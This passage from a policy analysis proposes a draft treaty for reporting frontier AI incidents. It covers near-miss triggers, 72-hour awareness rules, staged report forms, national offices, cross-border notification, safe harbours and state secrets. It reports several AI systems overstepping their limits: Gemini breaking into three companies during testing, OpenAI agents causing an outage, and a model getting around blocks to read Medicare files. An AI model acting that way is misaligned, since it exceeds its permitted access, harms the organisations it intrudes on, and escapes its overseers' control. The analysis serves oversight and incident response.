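The words "could have caused" cover events that nearly met one of the five descriptions. Under the draft, a near miss counts only if at least one safeguard failed and only luck, a person or a last remaining safeguard prevented the listed event. A break-in to a developer's network counts if an alarm stops the intruder from downloading the weights, but a failed login attempt does not, because the first safeguard worked.

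Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public, according to Fischer and Presta. A reporting duty that falls only on the developer would not work if the laboratory didn't tell the developer about an incident. The draft would give anyone who tests a frontier model 24 hours to tell its developer about a listed event, much as the EU's draft guidance does for businesses that use high-risk systems.

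The compute threshold leaves out smaller and open models. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 people had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Voluntary reports from users, as in Wong's pilot, are a better source of information about incidents involving such systems than mandatory reports from developers who cannot see how others use their tools.

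### When the deadline starts and what the firm sends

Under the draft, a firm counts as aware of a listed event once anyone working for it, including a contractor, has facts that support a reasonable belief that the event has happened. The firm does not need to know the cause or have proof.

Under that test alone, a firm would benefit from investigating slowly. The draft therefore limits how long a firm can take to decide whether a serious incident has occurred, as American reactor rules do, but allows 72 hours from the first sign. After that, the firm counts as aware unless it has ruled one out.

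If the outage that OpenAI's agents caused on 5 July was a first sign of lost control, OpenAI would have counted as aware on 8 July. Its first notice would have been due on 9 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began. The limit would also produce some false alarms, so a firm should be able to withdraw a notice in one line, without a penalty.

Developers worry about deadlines too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that a deadline which assumes the firm has already found the root cause will produce premature and unreliable reports. Staged reporting answers this fairly well, as long as the first form asks only for what a firm can know on the first day:

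| Report | Required fields |
|---|---|
| First notice | Incident number; contact on call at all hours; trigger; dates of the event and of awareness; model, version and whether it is public; whether the danger continues; countries known or likely to be affected; what others should do now |
| Update | Harm and who suffered it; chain of events; safeguards that failed; accounts, addresses and other traces the agent or thief left; similar earlier events |
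| Final report | Root cause; how long the firm took to notice and stop the incident; what it has changed; which logs and model versions it has kept |

A firm may answer "not known" in any field but may not leave one blank. The traces support GovAI's aim of tracing agents because a victim can compare them with its own logs. The model's version helps investigators spot patterns. Gomez and colleagues note that public records seldom link an incident to a particular version, so readers usually can't tell whether separate incidents involved the same one.

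The final deadline runs from containment because the firm may never recover a stolen model. Under the draft, a theft is contained when the firm has closed the thief's way in and finished its investigation. If the stolen copy turns up later, the firm reopens the file.

### One recipient in each state

Each state would name one office to receive reports from firms and exchange notices with other states. The office would send copies to the cybersecurity agency, the AI regulator or the police, as the National Response Center does for oil spills. The developer would not have to work out which of them to call during an incident.

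Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that an authority receiving reports needs secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. A small state may lack secure systems and technical competence, but it could share an office with its neighbours. If the EU joined the treaty, it could name the AI Office for all 27 member states.

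A body other than a regulator could receive the reports. Wei and Heim point out that NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the voluntary reporting system for American aviation, and that this helped pilots trust the system. They also warn that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. A separate office would still have to give the regulator the information needed to enforce the law, so firms would still fear fines.

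### When a state must tell others

National offices should receive many more reports than they forward. Pesticide reporting in the United States works this way. It has up to five levels, from local to national, and the upper levels mainly receive reports that are serious or generally useful.

The draft has two thresholds for onward notification:

- **One affected state.** If the victim or the danger is in an identifiable state, the office tells that state directly.
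- **All parties.** If nobody can tell which states are in danger, the office notifies the treaty's international body, which immediately forwards the notice to every party. This covers a stolen model, an agent still acting outside its developer's control, expert weapons help to somebody the police have not found, and serious harm that may spread.

In both cases the office has 24 hours from receiving the first notice. The text omits the words "where appropriate", which give officials much discretion under NIS2. All incidents below the thresholds go into a half-yearly summary that does not name firms.

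When an event poses a continuing danger, other states learn of it within five days of the first sign. The firm has up to three days to become aware of the event and one day to notify its national authority, and the state then has one day to notify other states. If the firm recognises the event at once, other states know within two days.

Officials will often have to decide before they know how bad an incident is. Gomez and colleagues would have them treat it as severe for the time being if the harm may be irreversible. They draw on an argument from environmental economics that when an action cannot be undone, it is worth giving something up to keep options open until better information arrives. A false alarm takes up a few hours of the other states' work, but they cannot recover the time lost if they respond late to a stolen model.

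### Preventing duplicate reports

Three devices could reduce duplicate filings, and the draft uses all of them, with limits.

A shared incident number is the easiest requirement to adopt. The first office to hear of an incident issues a number, and the firm puts it on every later filing about that incident, under any law and in any country. If Japan and Canada both forward a report on the same theft, the international body can see that there was only one theft. The firm must still make every filing. A victim and a developer may also report the same event separately and receive different numbers, so the international body needs the power to merge the numbers once somebody notices the match.

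Substituted compliance reduces the number of reports firms have to file. Under the draft, a report to one party would satisfy another party's minimum duty if that party's office received a copy by its own deadline. That condition comes from CIRCIA, the American law on cyberattack reporting. A common minimum also makes the arrangement much easier to run. If 20 countries compared their laws two at a time, they would need 190 agreements. With a common minimum, each country's law has to be checked only once against that minimum, for a total of 20 checks.

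Under the draft's lead-state rule, a developer would file in the state where it has its main establishment, because officials there can most easily question staff and inspect logs. A developer based in a state outside the treaty would file in any party where people use its model.

But a government may be reluctant to embarrass its own AI industry, and developers could move to a country with a lax authority. The lead state should therefore have no power to hold back the first notice. The firm would send the notice through a system that automatically copies the eight fields to the international body, which would forward them itself if the lead state missed its 24-hour deadline.

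### Closing gaps between states

Gomez and colleagues describe an AI system that is trained by a firm in one country, used by people in a second, and harmful to people in a third. Each government sees only part of what is happening. The one that sees the problem may have no power over the firm, and the incident may develop faster than any of the governments can respond.

The draft therefore puts the duty of onward notification on the state where the developer is based, any state where the model was in use during the incident, and any state where the harm occurs. Each must notify if it learns of an event above the threshold, and none may assume that another has done so. A state's notice can be a single line if another state has already sent one under the same number.

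The developer often sees the danger first but has the least reason to report it, and the victim knows more about the harm. If an AI agent from a country outside the treaty breaks into a bank in Nairobi, Kenya would still have to warn the other treaty members.

The AI developer and the victim may both fail to notice a campaign spread over many services. Gomez and colleagues cite Russian influence operations that produced no signal in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found these operations. Requiring firms to notify authorities of incidents will not uncover such cases.

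### Whether near misses would swamp the authorities

The Frontier Model Forum argues that reporting of near misses should be voluntary because broad mandatory triggers make the important reports hard to find. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which records a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, also recommends making reports mandatory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. GovAI wants reports to be mandatory for both.

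Firms could have thousands of near misses to report each year. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare of up to 300 near misses for every harm event. At that ratio, if ten frontier developers each had two harm events a year, there would be up to 6,000 near misses. Ireland's data protection authority received about 7,800 breach notifications in 2024, so one mid-sized office could handle the reports, especially if firms sent them in monthly batches.

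The ratio may be far higher for AI, because a developer can run millions of agent sessions a day. The draft therefore counts only near misses in which a safeguard failed. If there were still too many, the parties could let firms group events with the same cause.

Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. NASA's reporting system for American aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975, but its similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI resembles aviation, because AI firms compete fiercely and have hardly any labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes.

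The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says it has led to concrete improvements. But the members began by sharing with each other, and the Forum was still exploring what to share with governments. Because a treaty cannot rely on reports that governments may not get, mandatory reporting of near misses is the better choice for the few firms the draft covers. Everyone else could report voluntarily.

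### Whether firms would stay silent

Firms may write less, or nothing, if a report can be used as evidence against them. In a survey of American healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. Wei and Heim also describe firms that deliberately keep fewer records for fear of lawsuits. Keeping fewer records would be particularly damaging with AI, because the logs may be the only evidence of what an agent did.

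Some people think the fear is exaggerated. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Jeanmarie of The Future Society argues that a firm which reports incidents, learns from them and improves has documented evidence of due diligence. This argument is persuasive for a firm that acted on its reports, but it offers little reassurance to one whose earlier reports show that it knew about a weakness and did not fix it.

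*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. A total exemption would go too far, since a firm could confess to gross negligence and escape the consequences. The draft protects the report but not the conduct it describes:

- Nobody may use a timely and honest report as evidence against the firm that filed it.
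- Regulators and victims may still prove the same facts from logs, witnesses or their own investigations.
- The protection does not cover a late, false or missing report, and national law must penalise all three.
- Firms must preserve the relevant logs and model versions from the moment they become aware.

Reports of near misses should get stronger protection. Wei and Heim reviewed the literature and found agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, because it harmed no one.

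Penalties for failing to report incidents matter as much as protections for firms that report them. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that requiring firms to report data breaches to US state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms took more care.

If a treaty has national authorities pass reports to each other, a report that American courts are barred from using could reach a court in Germany. The safe harbour therefore has to apply in every country that receives the report, and each party would have to agree to honour it before receiving any details.

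### State secrets

States will hold back some facts. A report on a stolen model may reveal how the developer protects its other models, and intelligence agencies may want to watch the thief before anyone discloses the theft. Under Wong's proposal, exchanges should respect legitimate security and commercial concerns, and few states would sign a treaty that made no exception for them.

The draft lets a state withhold some fields, but the state must still send the notice. The notice must include the trigger, the date and whether the danger continues, and must mark any field the state has left out for security reasons. For example, "A frontier model was stolen on 7 December, and the thief still has it" reveals little that would help another thief, but gives other governments reason to check their defences.

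Reciprocity could encourage states to share more. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. The same rule would work well between states for technical detail, but urgent warnings should go to every party, because a country with no AI developers has little to contribute and can still be attacked.

The international body could also ask a state about a suspected incident, as WHO can with an outbreak, and require an answer within 24 hours. None of this would work well against a government determined to hide something. States would probably exclude military systems, and the draft contains no remedy for that.

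### Definitions that age and laws that go further

Any list written in 2026 will miss something that happens in 2030. The experts at The Future Society's meeting called this a "moving boundary" and wanted definitions broad enough to still apply as technology changes. The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions precise enough for firms to apply consistently. These aims conflict, and a closed list favours precision.

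The draft keeps the triggers and the calculation threshold in an annex that the parties review every year. An amendment would take effect after six months, except in a state that objects. The same kind of rule let 11 states reject the latest health amendments, so parties to this treaty could also end up with different duties. Requiring unanimous consent would be worse, because one state could block any amendment.

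The computation threshold will probably become outdated first, since developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computation. Triggers that describe events, such as the theft of a model, should last longer because they don't depend on the model's size.

A common minimum also lets states require more. Australia might demand reports within 12 hours, and the EU might add infringements of fundamental rights to the incidents firms must report. The minimum is designed this way because few governments would sign a treaty that weakened their own laws. Firms would still face different rules, but each party would have to accept the common form as the first notice and put its extra questions in a supplement. If one state's deadline is shorter, a firm will usually write one report in time to meet it and send that report to all the authorities it must notify.

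The greater danger is that a national legislature could treat the treaty's minimum list as a maximum and use it to override stricter state or provincial laws. The treaty should state that it does not require any party to lower existing protection, although this would not stop a legislature that wanted to lower it.

### The draft applied to the Medicare incident

The Medicare case is a good test of the draft's deadlines because, according to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI knew of its model's intrusion for a month before telling the Australian government.

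Suppose OpenAI became aware of the incident at noon on Friday 14 August, and the United States and Australia were both parties to the treaty and had each named an office. The model had accessed private files without permission, so the event counts as an intrusion. The model was no longer active on the portal, so the 72-hour deadline applies. All times are San Francisco time.

| Date | Under the draft | In reality |
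|---|---|---|
| 18 June | No deadline starts, because nobody at OpenAI knows | The model reaches the files |
| 14 August, noon | The 72 hours start | OpenAI learns of the incident (assumed date) |
| 17 August, noon | OpenAI's first notice to the US office is due | No known report to Australia |
| 18 August, noon | The US office's notice to Australia is due | No known notice |
| 29 August | OpenAI's update is due | No known report to Australia |
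| Mid-September | – | OpenAI emails the Australian government |
| 13 October | OpenAI's final report is due, if it contained the incident on 14 August | – |

The Australian office would have had the notice by 5 a.m. on Wednesday 19 August, Canberra time, about four weeks before the email. The notice would have contained:

- the incident number and a telephone number at OpenAI
- the trigger, intrusion
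- the dates, 18 June for the event and 14 August for awareness
- the name and version of the model, and whether the public could use it
- confirmation that the model was no longer active on the portal
- the country affected, Australia
- advice to check the portal's logs for 18 June and close the route the model had used

The update would have explained how the model got around the blocks and which files it opened. Australian officials could have learned by the end of August that the files held only aggregated data. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. If it could have answered "not known" in a first notice, it would not have had that reason to wait.

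No other country would have received an individual notice, because the danger had passed and the only known victim was Australian, but the case would have appeared in the half-yearly summary. If the model had still been moving through outside systems on 14 August, OpenAI would have had 24 hours to report it, and every party to the treaty would have known by noon on 16 August.

The draft would not have shortened the 57 days between the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery of it. Australia would have had its own duty to notify if the portal's operators had spotted the model, but they did not. To shorten that delay, the treaty would also have to require developers to monitor their agents, a requirement OpenAI itself has asked California to impose.
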